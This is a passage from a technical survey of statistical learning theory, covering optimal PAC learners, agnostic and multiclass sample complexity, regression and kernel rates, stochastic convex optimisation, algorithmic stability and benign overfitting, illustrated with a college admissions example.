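The algorithm needs about n^0.79 subsamples, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 students. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proves that bagging, a much older method introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996, attains the same rate. Bagging draws random samples with replacement from the data, runs ERM on each and takes a vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18·log(2n/δ) of these samples, which is 233 for n = 10,000 and 95% confidence. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) constructs another voting learner and bounds its training time, prediction time and error.

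Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that three rules are enough. Their learner splits the data into three equal parts, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. In the example with student types, each rule names a type missing from its own third of the data, and the vote is wrong only if two rules name the same common type. If ERM always names the first missing type on a fixed list, this happens in about 16% of samples. The expected risk of the vote is then about 0.0001, compared with 0.0004 for one rule trained on all the data.

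The constant in the theorem is 10 million. For the college's lines and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 60 million students, so it establishes the rate of convergence but doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

#### Classes where a single rule is enough

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that all ERM rules attain the rate 1/n for every distribution if a quantity called the star number is finite. Otherwise, the best guarantee that covers all ERM rules is of order log n/n. The star number is the largest number of points for which H contains a central rule and, for each point, another rule that disagrees with the central one on that point and none of the others.

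Threshold rules on one score have star number 2, because moving a threshold slightly can change the prediction only for the nearest student on either side. Lines in the plane have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any one student from the rest when they all lie on a circle, however many there are.

A well-chosen ERM rule can still avoid the logarithm. Suppose each candidate rule predicts graduation when every score lies within some range, so it corresponds to a rectangle. The smallest rectangle that contains all sampled graduates attains the optimal rate, although other rectangles that fit the sample may not. Every ERM rule attains the optimal rate when the candidate rules are lines through the origin and the inputs come from a log-concave distribution with equal spread in all directions, such as a standard normal.

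### Classification without a perfect rule

In the agnostic setting, empirical risk minimization (ERM) attains the optimal rate of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the sample size. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, recall the classical result that this rate holds uniformly over distributions exactly when d is finite. If d is infinite, the worst-case excess risk does not go to zero, although the excess risk for a fixed distribution still can.

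The rate √(d/n) ignores how small the best achievable risk B is. A loss of 0 or 1 with mean B has a variance of at most B, so there is less noise when B is small. The lower bound that takes this into account is of order

√(B·d/n) + d/n

For lines and 10,000 students, this is about 0.008 when B = 0.2 and 0.002 when B = 0.01, ignoring constants. The rate √(d/n) gives 0.017 in both cases.

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that for some classes, the first term is larger by a factor of √log(1/B) for every proper learner, including ERM. The factor is 1.3 for B = 0.2 and 2.1 for B = 0.01. In the paper's example, the response is always 1, and every rule in H is wrong about exactly d of about d/B types of student. A proper learner must therefore be wrong about d types, so it should choose the rarest. But with so many types, the sample underrepresents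 some by chance, typically by about √(2·log(1/B)) standard deviations, which makes them look rarer than they are.

Their own learner avoids this loss by searching for two nearly optimal rules that disagree often. Exactly one of the two is wrong about each disputed student, so the disputed students account for a large share of the errors, and the error rate among the others is below B. The learner repeats the search among the undisputed students until their error rate is low enough to offset the logarithm. It then trains one rule for the undisputed students and another for the disputed ones. The d/n term in the guarantee has an extra factor of log⁵(n/d), which is about 35,000 for lines and 10,000 students.

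In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy closed the remaining gap in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. They treat the 2^n ways of labelling n students as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two labellings that differ for one student. Predicting that student's label from the other n − 1 labels means choosing one end of an edge. The number of mistakes on the true labelling is the number of its edges where the learner chooses the other end. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that the learner can choose the ends so that, for every labelling, it makes at most

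k + 120·√(d·k) + 7,202·d

mistakes, where k is the smallest number of mistakes that any rule in H makes on that labelling. Dividing by n gives an expression of the same form as the lower bound. To get a guarantee for new students, they average predictors trained on growing portions of the sample and use held-out data to turn the average into a yes-or-no rule. The learner attains the optimal rate for every B without knowing B. The constant in the abstract's bound is 700 million, so this result also concerns only the rate.

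If each outcome flips with probability 0.1, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and rates near 1/n are possible again. But Hanneke shows in *Refined Error Bounds* that no learner can now remove the logarithm when the star number is infinite. For example, suppose that one of u equally common types of student usually drops out and all the others usually graduate. The college needs about log u students of each type to find the exceptional one, because with fewer, some ordinary type will probably look exceptional by chance. It therefore needs about u·log u students in total to avoid an error of order 1/u. With fewer, voting does not help, because the data do not identify the exceptional type.

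### Linear regression

Suppose the response is ⟨w, x⟩ plus noise with mean zero and variance at most σ², for an unknown vector w of d weights. When n is much larger than d, least squares, which is ERM for squared loss, has excess risk of about σ²d/n, or about σ²/n for each weight.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that no learner for this problem has a smaller worst-case expected excess risk than least squares, whatever the distribution of the inputs. That worst-case risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every input distribution, and exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1) for Gaussian inputs with mean zero. With 500 weights and 1,000 students, both values are close to σ², which is twice σ²d/n.

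For some inputs the worst-case error is infinite. Suppose 1% of students come from abroad, and one input is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. A sample of 100 students contains none of them with probability 0.37, and the college then has no information about the weight on that input. Since the theorem allows arbitrarily large weights, the error has no upper limit. A larger sample reduces this probability, but never to zero. Mourtada therefore assumes for the upper bounds that the inputs do not concentrate near any plane. With a further condition on the inputs' fourth moments, the rate σ²d/n also holds when the true mean response is not linear.

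#### When only a few variables matter

Suppose the college has 1,000 measurements per student, but only k = 5 have non-zero weights. If the college knew which five, the excess risk with 10,000 students would be about 0.0005σ². Least squares on all 1,000 measurements gives about 0.11σ².

The best possible worst-case risk lies between these values. Guo, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression*, prove that for independent standard normal inputs and normal noise it is asymptotically

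2σ²k·log(d/k)/n

which is about 0.0053σ² here. The limit requires k/d and k·log(d/k)/n to go to zero. Not knowing which variables matter therefore costs a factor of 2·log(d/k), about 11.

This factor comes from the largest estimation errors. The error in each estimated weight has a standard deviation of about σ/√n. Among d irrelevant variables, the k largest errors are about σ·√(2·log(d/k)/n). A true weight somewhat smaller than that is hard to distinguish from noise. If all k true weights are about this size and the learner misses them, the loss is k times the square of that size, which equals the formula.

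ERM over all predictors with at most k non-zero weights attains this order, but a direct search would have to check about eight trillion sets of five variables. The lasso instead minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is a convex problem. Van der Laan notes that this is equivalent to ERM over weight vectors with a bound on that sum. According to Guo and colleagues, the lasso attains the optimal order when no small group of inputs is close to linearly dependent, and they use it to prove their sharp upper bound.

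The sample size n must be larger than about k·log(d/k) for this rate to apply. For fixed inputs, Guo and colleagues quote a lower bound that contains the term exp(C·k·log(d/k)/n)/n, with a constant C > 0. Once k·log(d/k) is much larger than n·log n, that term dominates and the unavoidable error grows exponentially in k·log(d/k)/n.

### Smooth functions

Suppose the college only assumes that the mean response is a smooth function of D scores between 0 and 1. Smoothness s means roughly that the function has s bounded derivatives, so s = 1 means bounded slopes. The college can divide the cube of possible scores into cells of side w and fit a low-degree polynomial (a constant for s = 1) in each cell by least squares.

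Within a cell, the best polynomial differs from the true function by about w^s, so the squared approximation error is w^(2s). There are w^(-D) cells, each with a fixed number of weights, so the estimation error is of order w^(-D)/n. Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. Setting them equal gives

w^(2s) = w^(-D)/n, so w = n^(-1/(2s+D))

and the excess risk is of order w^(2s) = n^(-2s/(2s+D)).

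Halving the excess risk takes 2^(1+D/(2s)) times as much data. With smoothness s = 1, that is 4 times as much for D = 2 and 2,048 times as much for D = 20. With s = 2, the factors are 2.8 for D = 2 and 64 for D = 20. For a million students and s = 1, the excess risk is about 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.28 in twenty, ignoring constants. With twenty scores, the function would need smoothness s = 10 to reach the same rate as with two scores and s = 1.

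No learner can improve the exponent. A flat function with one bump added per cell, each of height w^s and pointing up or down, shows why. About n·w^D students fall in each cell, and the learner can tell the bump's direction from them only if n·w^D·w^(2s) is at least of order σ². The cell size above is borderline, so the learner gets a fixed share of the bumps wrong and has an error of order w^(2s).

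The critical radius gives the same rate. For functions of smoothness s, log N(ε) grows like ε^(-D/s), so the entropy exponent is p = D/s and the rate n^(-2/(2+p)) becomes n^(-2s/(2s+D)). According to *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013), ERM over a convex set attains this rate when p < 2. If s = 1, then p = D, so this condition holds only for one-dimensional problems.

Heavy-tailed noise can slow ERM further. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2025) cites a result of Han and Wellner for p < 2. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has m finite moments, the bound on the excess risk has an extra term of order n^(-(1−1/m)). For increasing functions of one score (p = 1), the rate n^(-2/3) still holds if m is at least 3, but the bound is n^(-1/2) if the noise has only a finite variance (m = 2).

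### Kernel methods

Kernel methods replace the cells with a fixed sequence of functions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Together with the input distribution, it determines uncorrelated functions φ₁, φ₂, … with mean square 1 and eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … that go to zero. H contains the sums Σⱼ wⱼ·√μⱼ·φⱼ with Σⱼ wⱼ² ≤ 1, so a predictor can contain only a little of φⱼ when μⱼ is small.

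If the learner estimates only the first m components, the estimation error is about σ²m/n. The components that it leaves out add at most μ_(m+1) to the risk, because the squared weights add up to at most 1. For μ_j = j^(-a), the two errors balance when m is about n^(1/(a+1)), which gives an excess risk of order

n^(-a/(a+1))

With a = 2 and 10,000 students, the learner can estimate about 22 components, and the excess risk is about 0.002. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, about log n components are enough and the rate is (log n)/n. Ridge regression, the usual kernel method, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights w_j, which shrinks the later components gradually instead of cutting them off. Mourtada's bounds depend on the spectrum and the size of the target's weights, but not explicitly on the number of dimensions.

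The dimension still affects the rate through the eigenvalues. For a kernel whose predictors have smoothness s in D dimensions, μ_j typically falls like j^(-2s/D). Substituting a = 2s/D gives n^(-2s/(2s+D)) again. A bounded kernel has eigenvalues with a finite sum, so a must exceed 1 and the rate is always faster than n^(-1/2). This requires s > D/2, which for 20 scores means more than ten derivatives.

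### Why ERM can fail over very large classes

According to Kur and Rakhlin, Birgé and Massart proved in 1993 that ERM attains the optimal rate for p < 2. For p > 2, the general upper bound for ERM is n^(-1/p), the same order as the uniform deviation, while the best possible rate is n^(-2/(2+p)). With p = 4 and a million students, these rates are 0.032 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The reason is that a very large class contains functions with fine ripples that can fit the noise. Suppose the true mean response is h*, and H contains few other functions near h* but does contain a function h₁ at mean squared distance r from it, along with a great many finely rippled versions of h₁. One of these versions fits the noise well enough to lower the empirical risk by order n^(-1/p). If r is smaller than this reduction, ERM selects the rippled h₁ over h*. The excess risk of ERM is then at least about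 r, which can be of order n^(-1/p).

A learner can avoid the ripples by searching a coarse net instead of H. With a net of radius ε, the squared approximation error is ε² and the estimation error is log N(ε)/n = ε^(-p)/n. They balance at ε = n^(-1/(2+p)), which gives the optimal rate. The ripples that mislead ERM have a height of about n^(-1/p), which is too small for this net to include. Cell-wise polynomials work for the same reason. They restrict least squares to a smaller set, whose size the college adjusts to n. This is optimal for every s, even where least squares over all smooth functions may not be.

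ERM attains the optimal rate for some very large classes. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) proves this for functions that increase in each of several variables, a class with p > 2 in three or more dimensions. *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) proves it for bounded convex functions. According to the second paper, classes with p > 2 are analyzed case by case, and no general geometric condition is known.

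Even where ERM is optimal in the worst case, it may not converge faster when the true function is simple, if the class is very large. Kur and Rakhlin show that for convex sets with p > 2 and fixed inputs, ERM's squared error is at least of the order of the squared Gaussian complexity, whatever the true function. For convex functions of eight variables with bounded slope, the complexity is of order n^(-1/4), so the squared error is at least of order n^(-1/2), even if the true function is constant.

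### Neural networks as classes of functions

#### Counting weights

Ding and colleagues bound the error of ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, t) for a weighted sum t of their inputs. The networks minimise the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a cut-off. For L layers of M units each, the mean squared error is at most of order

(L·M)²/n + a²

up to logarithms and terms that depend on the cut-off and the noise. Here a is the root-mean-square distance from the true mean response to the nearest network. Such a network has about P = L·M² weights, so (L·M)² = P·L. For ten layers of 100 units, P is about 100,000 and P·L is a million, so the bound is informative only for samples well above a million.

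Ding and colleagues also show that the probability of a large error falls exponentially for all large cut-offs, even when the noise has infinite variance. An earlier guarantee of this kind required finite variance and a cut-off small relative to a power of n.

For a target of smoothness s, networks with P weights and about log P layers can approximate the target roughly as well as P cells can, with approximation error a of order P^(-s/D) up to logarithmic factors. Balancing a² against P/n again gives the rate n^(-2s/(2s+D)), so networks have no better exponent than cells for general smooth targets.

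#### Bounding the size of the weights

A bound on the size of the weights can replace the count. Consider networks with one hidden layer, x ↦ a₁·max(0, ⟨w₁, x⟩) + a₂·max(0, ⟨w₂, x⟩) + …, with any number of units. Suppose the inputs and the vectors w_j have length at most 1, and the absolute values of the a_j add up to at most c. The correlation of such a network with random signs is at most c times that of its best single unit. By the contraction principle, a unit correlates with the signs no better than a linear function does, apart from a factor of 2 for the absolute value. Since the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions is at most 1/√n,

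Rad_n(H) ≤ 2c/√n

With c = 10 and a million records, this is 0.02, even if the network has a billion units.

The same argument works for deeper networks, but each further layer multiplies the bound by 2c, where c now limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights into each unit of that layer. With c = 2, ten further layers multiply the bound by about a million. Sharper proofs avoid the factor of 2 at each layer, but the bound is still multiplied by the product of the limits, which here is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

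#### Targets built from simple parts

Networks can do much better than cells when the target is a composition of functions with few inputs. Suppose 20 scores determine the mean response through a tree of 19 functions of two variables each. The first functions combine pairs of scores, and later ones combine the results. If every function has slopes of at most 1 in each variable, the error in approximating the mean response is at most 19 times the largest error in approximating any one function.

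A network can approximate each function with a separate group of units, so the number of weights it needs depends on two dimensions instead of twenty. Balancing the errors as before gives a rate of n^(-2s/(2s+2)), up to logarithmic factors, or n^(-1/2) when s = 1. Ignoring constants, this is 0.001 for a million students, compared with 0.28 for a method that treats the target as a general function of 20 scores. No learner can have a better exponent, because the target might depend on only two of the scores.

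The college does not need to know which scores belong together, because the set of networks includes every arrangement. The improvement comes from the restriction on the target, though, and does not require a network. The tree can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so the set of all such compositions has an entropy exponent of 2/s instead of 20/s, and searching a suitable net of these compositions would attain the same rate.

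## Can a learner converge when the empirical risks do not converge uniformly?

Most upper bounds for ERM so far rely on uniform convergence, either over all of H or over the predictors close to the best one. In binary classification, no learner can have a worst-case guarantee without uniform convergence. Suppose H has infinite VC dimension, so for any n it shatters some set of 2n points. Let these points be equally likely, and set the response at each by a fair coin flip. Whatever the flips, some rule in H has zero risk. But n records cover at most half of the points, and a learner can only guess the responses at the others, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. If the VC dimension d is finite, Δ_n falls at least as fast as √(d/n) for every distribution, so ERM learns.

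Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, show that with more general losses, a problem can be learnable even when the empirical risks do not converge uniformly. A trivial example, which goes back to Vapnik, adds to any H, however rich, one predictor whose loss is lower than every other predictor's on every record. ERM always picks this predictor and has no excess risk, even though Δ_n may never shrink. This cannot happen in binary classification, because a very rich H always contains other rules that fit the sample equally well.

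### Many labels

In classification with more than two labels, a learner can also converge when the empirical risks do not converge uniformly. Suppose each rule h_A has a set A of student types, and predicts the label "A" for types in A and "none" for all others. If h_A is correct and the sample contains a student from A, that student's label reveals the whole rule. If every label in the sample is "none", the learner can predict "none" for everyone, which is wrong only on A. If A contains more than 1% of students, the probability that none of 300 records is from A is below 5%. So 300 records are enough for an error of at most 1% with probability above 95%, however many types there are.

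This learner is a form of ERM, but another form fails. Suppose there are a million equally common types and the correct label is always "none". ERM may choose the set of all types missing from the sample. That rule fits a sample of 300 records perfectly but is wrong about at least 99.97% of students, so Δ_n is close to 1 even though the problem is easy.

Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) prove in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that the graph dimension governs how many examples the worst ERM rule needs in realizable problems. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points with a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some rule in H agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. In the example it equals the number of types. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set whose points can each be assigned two different labels such that H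 produces every combination of them, and in the example it is 1. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension, so for a fixed number of labels both are finite or both are infinite, and learnability again coincides with uniform convergence.

With infinitely many labels, neither dimension decides whether a class is learnable. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, prove that the DS dimension does, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. It is the size of the largest set of points on which H produces a pseudo-cube: a finite set of label patterns in which, for every pattern and every point, some other pattern differs at that point only. With two labels, this is ordinary shattering. With more, a pseudo-cube can be sparser. Suppose two points have the six patterns

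a1, b1, b2, c2, c3, a3

Each pattern has a neighbour that differs only in the letter and one that differs only in the number, so the DS dimension is 2. But no two letters both occur with the same two numbers, so the Natarajan dimension is 1.

A pseudo-cube is an obstacle because even when the labels at all points but one are known, the last point has at least two possible labels. If all patterns are equally likely, the learner gets that label wrong at least half the time. Brukhim and colleagues show that this is the only obstacle. Their learner first finds a short list of labels that probably contains the right one, then chooses from the list. They also construct an unlearnable class whose Natarajan dimension is 1.

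Their bound for realizable problems was of order d^(3/2)/n, where d is now the DS dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) improves it to the optimal d/n, with a constant of only 9.64, by proving a 2014 conjecture by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz. The theorem also covers the college's lines, because the DS and VC dimensions are equal when there are only two labels. If one line is perfect, fewer than 10,000 students are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

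Without a perfect rule, two dimensions matter, as *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) found. With Pabbaraju's result, the optimal excess risk is of order

√(d_N/n) + d_DS/n

up to logarithms, where d_N is the Natarajan dimension and d_DS the DS dimension. According to *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), d_DS controls whether the learner's candidate labels include a correct one, and d_N controls the choice among them. For d_N = 1, d_DS = 100 and n = 10,000, each term is 0.01, whereas the earlier bound √(d_DS^(3/2)/n) gives 0.32. If each input can have several correct answers and there are infinitely many labels, the natural extension of the DS dimension no longer decides learnability, and *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) replaces it with another dimension.

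### Convex problems where ERM fails

In stochastic convex optimisation, a predictor is a vector h of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Each record's loss is a convex function of h that changes by at most the distance h moves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that even in this setting, ERM can fail while other methods succeed.

Suppose the college wants to summarise its typical student by d test scores, and each student has taken a random half of the tests. The loss of a summary h is its distance from the student's scores, counting only the tests the student took. Suppose every student would score 0 on every test, so the best summary is h = 0, with zero risk. If nobody in the sample took test j, a summary with 1 for test j and 0 elsewhere also fits the sample perfectly, but its true risk is ½ because half of all students take that test. In a sample of n students, each test has probability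 2^(-n) of being taken by nobody, so when d is at least 2^n (about a million tests for 20 students), the probability that there is at least one such test is above 0.63.

ERM could still choose h = 0. To rule that out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let d be infinite and add the small term 0.01·Σ 2^(-i)·(h_i − 1)² to the loss, which makes the empirical minimiser unique. If test i is not taken in the sample, only this term depends on h_i, so the minimiser lies on the edge of the ball and has length 1. Its risk is at least ½ for every sample size, while h = 0 has a risk of at most 0.01.

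#### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent solves every such problem at a rate that does not depend on d. It starts at h₁ = 0 and uses each record once. For record t, it computes the gradient g_t of the loss at h_t and moves to h_t − η·g_t, or to the nearest point of the ball if h_t − η·g_t lies outside the ball. The output is the average of h₁, …, h_n.

Let h* be the best predictor. Each step changes the squared distance to h* by at most −2η·⟨g_t, h_t − h*⟩ + η². This squared distance is at most 1 at the start and never negative, so adding up the steps gives

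Σ ⟨g_t, h_t − h*⟩ ≤ 1/(2η) + ηn/2

For η = 1/√n, the right-hand side is √n. By convexity, each term on the left is at least the loss of h_t on record t minus the loss of h* on the same record. Because h_t depends only on earlier records, the expected value of this difference is the expected excess risk of h_t. The average predictor therefore has an expected excess risk of at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records, in any number of dimensions.

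#### How many records ERM needs

The example with tests needs exponentially many dimensions, but *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives one that needs only 6n. In d dimensions, take a set W of 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two at least 60 degrees apart. Each record contains a random half of W, and its loss is the largest of ½ and the products ⟨v, h⟩ for v in that half. When n is at most d/6, the probability is above one half that some vector w is in none of the sampled halves. The predictor h = w then has a loss of ½ on every sampled record, the lowest possible value, but its true risk is ¾. Feldman shows that such failures can still occur with smooth losses or a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. If the losses are bounded but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail at every sample size in two dimensions.

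Feldman proved that, in the worst case, ERM needs at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² records to reach an excess risk of ε, while uniform convergence needs d/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) showed in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* that d/ε + 1/ε² records are also enough for every ERM rule, up to a logarithmic factor. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) notes that the guarantee extends to approximate minimisers whose error is a small multiple of ε.

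| Quantity, worst case | Order | d = 1,000, n = 10,000 | d = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform deviation Δ_n | √(d/n) | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Excess risk of the worst ERM rule | d/n + 1/√n | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Excess risk of stochastic gradient descent | 1/√n | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The numbers omit constants and logarithms. To see why ERM does better than Δ_n suggests, suppose the losses are smooth and h* lies inside the ball. Carmon and colleagues draw the tangent to each record's loss at h*. Each loss is convex, so it lies above its tangent. Averaged over the distribution, the tangents are flat, so the excess risk of h is the average height of the losses above their tangents at h. These heights are never negative, so if their true average is 2ε, about 1/ε records are enough to make a sample average below ε unlikely. (It likewise takes about 1/ε tosses to distinguish a coin that lands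 heads with probability ε from one with probability 2ε.) A union bound over a net of (1/ε)^d predictors raises this to d/ε records. Averaged over the sample, the tangents may not be flat, but they add only a linear function, whose error is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

Feldman's example still has a good empirical minimiser, h = 0. Feldman asked whether a unique minimiser could fail in dimension proportional to n, and Burla and Livni (2026) showed that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. Their problem has d = 6n, and with probability at least one half, every predictor whose empirical risk is within order n^(-3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. One block of coordinates records which data the sample contains, and a convex term in the loss then pushes a second block towards the vector that is bad for that sample in Feldman's construction.

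Their result also limits how long it is safe to train. Ordinary gradient descent uses all n records in each of T steps of size η. With T = n² and η = n^(-3/2), it reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n. Once ηT exceeds √n, its worst-case excess risk is at least of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)). For 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the excess risk is about 0.01 at ηT = 100, but the worst case is at least 0.1 at ηT = 10,000 and of order 1 at ηT = 1,000,000. Every problem of this kind has some predictor that generalises well and has an empirical risk within order n^(-1/2) of the lowest. Burla and Livni leave open whether all predictors within a given distance of the lowest empirical risk can fail when that distance is between n^(-3/2) and n^(-1/2).

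### Algorithmic stability

A learner is stable if replacing one record hardly changes its losses. Let A(S) be the predictor it returns from the sample S = (z₁, …, z_n), and let S_i be the same sample with z_i replaced by an independent new record z′_i. If the losses of A(S) and A(S_i) on z differ by at most γ for every sample, every i and every record z, then the expected gap between the risk and the empirical risk of A(S) is at most γ.

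The proof only swaps names. The record z′_i is new to A(S), so the expected loss of A(S) on z′_i is the expected risk. The expected empirical risk is the average over i of the expected loss of A(S) on z_i. Since z_i and z′_i have the same distribution, we can exchange them, which turns that loss into the loss of A(S_i) on z′_i. Hence

E[R(A(S)) − R_n(A(S))] = (1/n)·Σ E[loss of A(S) on z′_i − loss of A(S_i) on z′_i] ≤ γ

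The size of H does not appear in the bound. If the empirical risk of A(S) is also on average within ε of the minimum, the expected excess risk is at most γ + ε, because the expected value of B(P_n) is at most B(P).

ERM is stable when every loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least λ. Let the loss change by at most L times the distance h moves, let h minimise the empirical risk on S, and let h′ minimise it on S_i. The two empirical risks differ only in one record, so R_n(h′) − R_n(h) is at most (2L/n)·|h′ − h|. By strong convexity it is at least (λ/2)·|h′ − h|². Together these give

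|h′ − h| ≤ 4L/(λn), so γ ≤ 4L²/(λn)

For a loss that is only convex, regularised ERM adds the penalty (λ/2)·|h|², which makes it strongly convex. In the unit ball with L = 1, the penalty costs at most λ/2, and the expected excess risk is at most

λ/2 + 4(1 + λ)²/(λn)

With λ = √(8/n), this is about 2.8/√n, or 0.029 for 10,000 records in any dimension.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the uniform deviation stays large after they add the penalty, because predictors along an untaken test still have a lower empirical risk than true risk. The penalty therefore does not work by making H smaller. A fixed limit r on the length of h would not replace the penalty, because r has to go to zero when every student scores 0, but to 1 when every student scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the others.

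Stability also explains why some methods converge when the VC dimension cannot. Rakhlin (2006), in *Applications of Empirical Processes in Learning Theory*, recounts that Rogers, Devroye and Wagner used stability to analyse nearest-neighbour rules, which predict from the k most similar records and can produce almost any pattern of labels. Rakhlin also proves that ERM over Donsker classes is stable when far fewer than √n records are replaced. This holds even when two rules have nearly equal true risk, because their error counts on the sample typically differ by about √n, so changing far fewer records rarely changes which rule ERM selects.

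Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable in the worst case exactly when some stable learner comes close to minimising the empirical risk for every distribution. They measure stability by the change in loss when one record is replaced, averaged over the choice of record. To build a stable learner from any successful one, they run it on only √n of the n records. Replacing any of the other records then has no effect, but most of the data goes unused. If the original learner has a rate of n^(-1/2), their bound on the gap between the new learner's empirical risk and the minimum contains the term 3n^(-1/8), which is 0.95 for 10,000 records.

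### Predictors that fit the training data exactly

Many large models classify every training example correctly, including the noisy ones. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a problem where a predictor that does this generalises well, but every two-sided uniform bound is nearly vacuous.

In a version with simpler scaling, the response y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to a·y, and D noise coordinates, which form a normal vector of length about 1. The learner sets w to the average of y_i·x_i over the sample and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so a prediction is correct when y·⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Let n = 1,000, D = 100,000 and a² = 0.0005. For a new record, y·⟨w, x⟩ is 0.0005 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so the error rate is below one in a million.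 For a training record, the record's own noise vector is part of w and adds about 0.001 to y·⟨w, x⟩, so the training error is almost certainly zero.

If we reverse the noise vector in every training record and leave the signals and responses unchanged, the new sample is exactly as likely as the original. But each record's own noise now contributes −0.001 to y·⟨w, x⟩, which brings the total to about −0.0005, so w is almost certainly wrong on all 1,000 reversed records.

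Suppose we shrink H to the predictors that the learner produces from the most typical 95% of samples. For at least 90% of samples, both the sample and its reversal are typical, so the set contains w when we observe the reversed sample. The empirical risk of w is then 1, while its true risk is almost 0. A two-sided bound that holds for all typical samples must therefore be close to 1. The example does not rule out one-sided bounds on R(h) − R_n(h), which are what a learner needs. In the shrunken set, such a bound can be tiny, but only because every predictor there already has a tiny risk, so using the bound to explain that low risk would be circular.

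#### Benign overfitting

In regression with noisy responses, the gap between risk and empirical risk persists even for the learned predictor alone if that predictor is linear and passes through every data point. Its empirical squared error is then zero, but its risk is at least the noise variance σ², so Δ_n is at least σ² for every n. By the identity above, no stability bound can be smaller than σ² either, but the excess risk can still go to zero.

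Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determine when this happens for the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Let k be the smallest number for which the variances after the k-th add up to at least a constant times n·λ_(k+1). Let m be the effective number of these remaining weak directions:

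m = (Σ_(j>k) λ_j)² / Σ_(j>k) λ_j²

Under conditions on the tails of the inputs and the noise, the noise then adds an excess risk of order

σ²·(k/n + n/m)

and the lower bound has the same order. Overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n, m is much larger than n, and the total variance is much smaller than n·λ₁. The last condition ensures that the predictor still learns the signal.

For example, suppose 10 directions have variance 1 and a million others have variance 0.000001 each. With n = 1,000, the formula gives σ²·(0.01 + 0.001), ignoring constants. The predictor estimates the ten strong weights almost as usual and uses the weak directions to fit the noise in each response. There are so many weak directions that a new input barely overlaps with the ones used to fit this noise.

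The variances λ_j must fall neither too fast nor too slowly. If λ_j = j^(-2), the variances after the first k add up to only about k·λ_(k+1), so k has to be of order n and the excess risk does not go to zero. Kernel ridge regression, which doesn't fit the noise exactly, has a rate of n^(-2/3) for the same variances. Overfitting is benign for some fixed infinite sequences, such as λ_j = 1/(j·log²(j + 1)), but k is then about n/log n, so the contribution of the noise falls only like 1/log n. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of low-variance directions grows with n.

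#### Uniform convergence over smaller sets

A uniform bound can still explain benign overfitting if it covers only predictors that fit the sample exactly. For normally distributed inputs, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, show that all such weight vectors of length at most B have a risk of at most about

B²·T/n

where T is the total variance in the weak directions. In the example, T = 1. Storing the noise adds about nσ²/T to the squared length of the learned weights, so B² is about |w*|² + nσ²/T, where w* is the true weight vector. The bound is therefore about σ² + |w*|²/1,000, close to the lowest possible risk. This is not a bound on Δ_n, because the set of exact fits changes with the sample.

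*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) instead compares the learned predictor with a simpler surrogate that has nearly the same risk. In the example with reversed noise, we can drop the noise coordinates from w. This leaves one fixed rule, which predicts the sign of the signal coordinate, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to control its risk. The comparison is easy here because we know which coordinate carries the signal. For a trained neural network, we would first have to find a suitable surrogate and then prove that its risk is close to the network's.

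## How fast is learning when the distribution stays fixed and only the sample grows?

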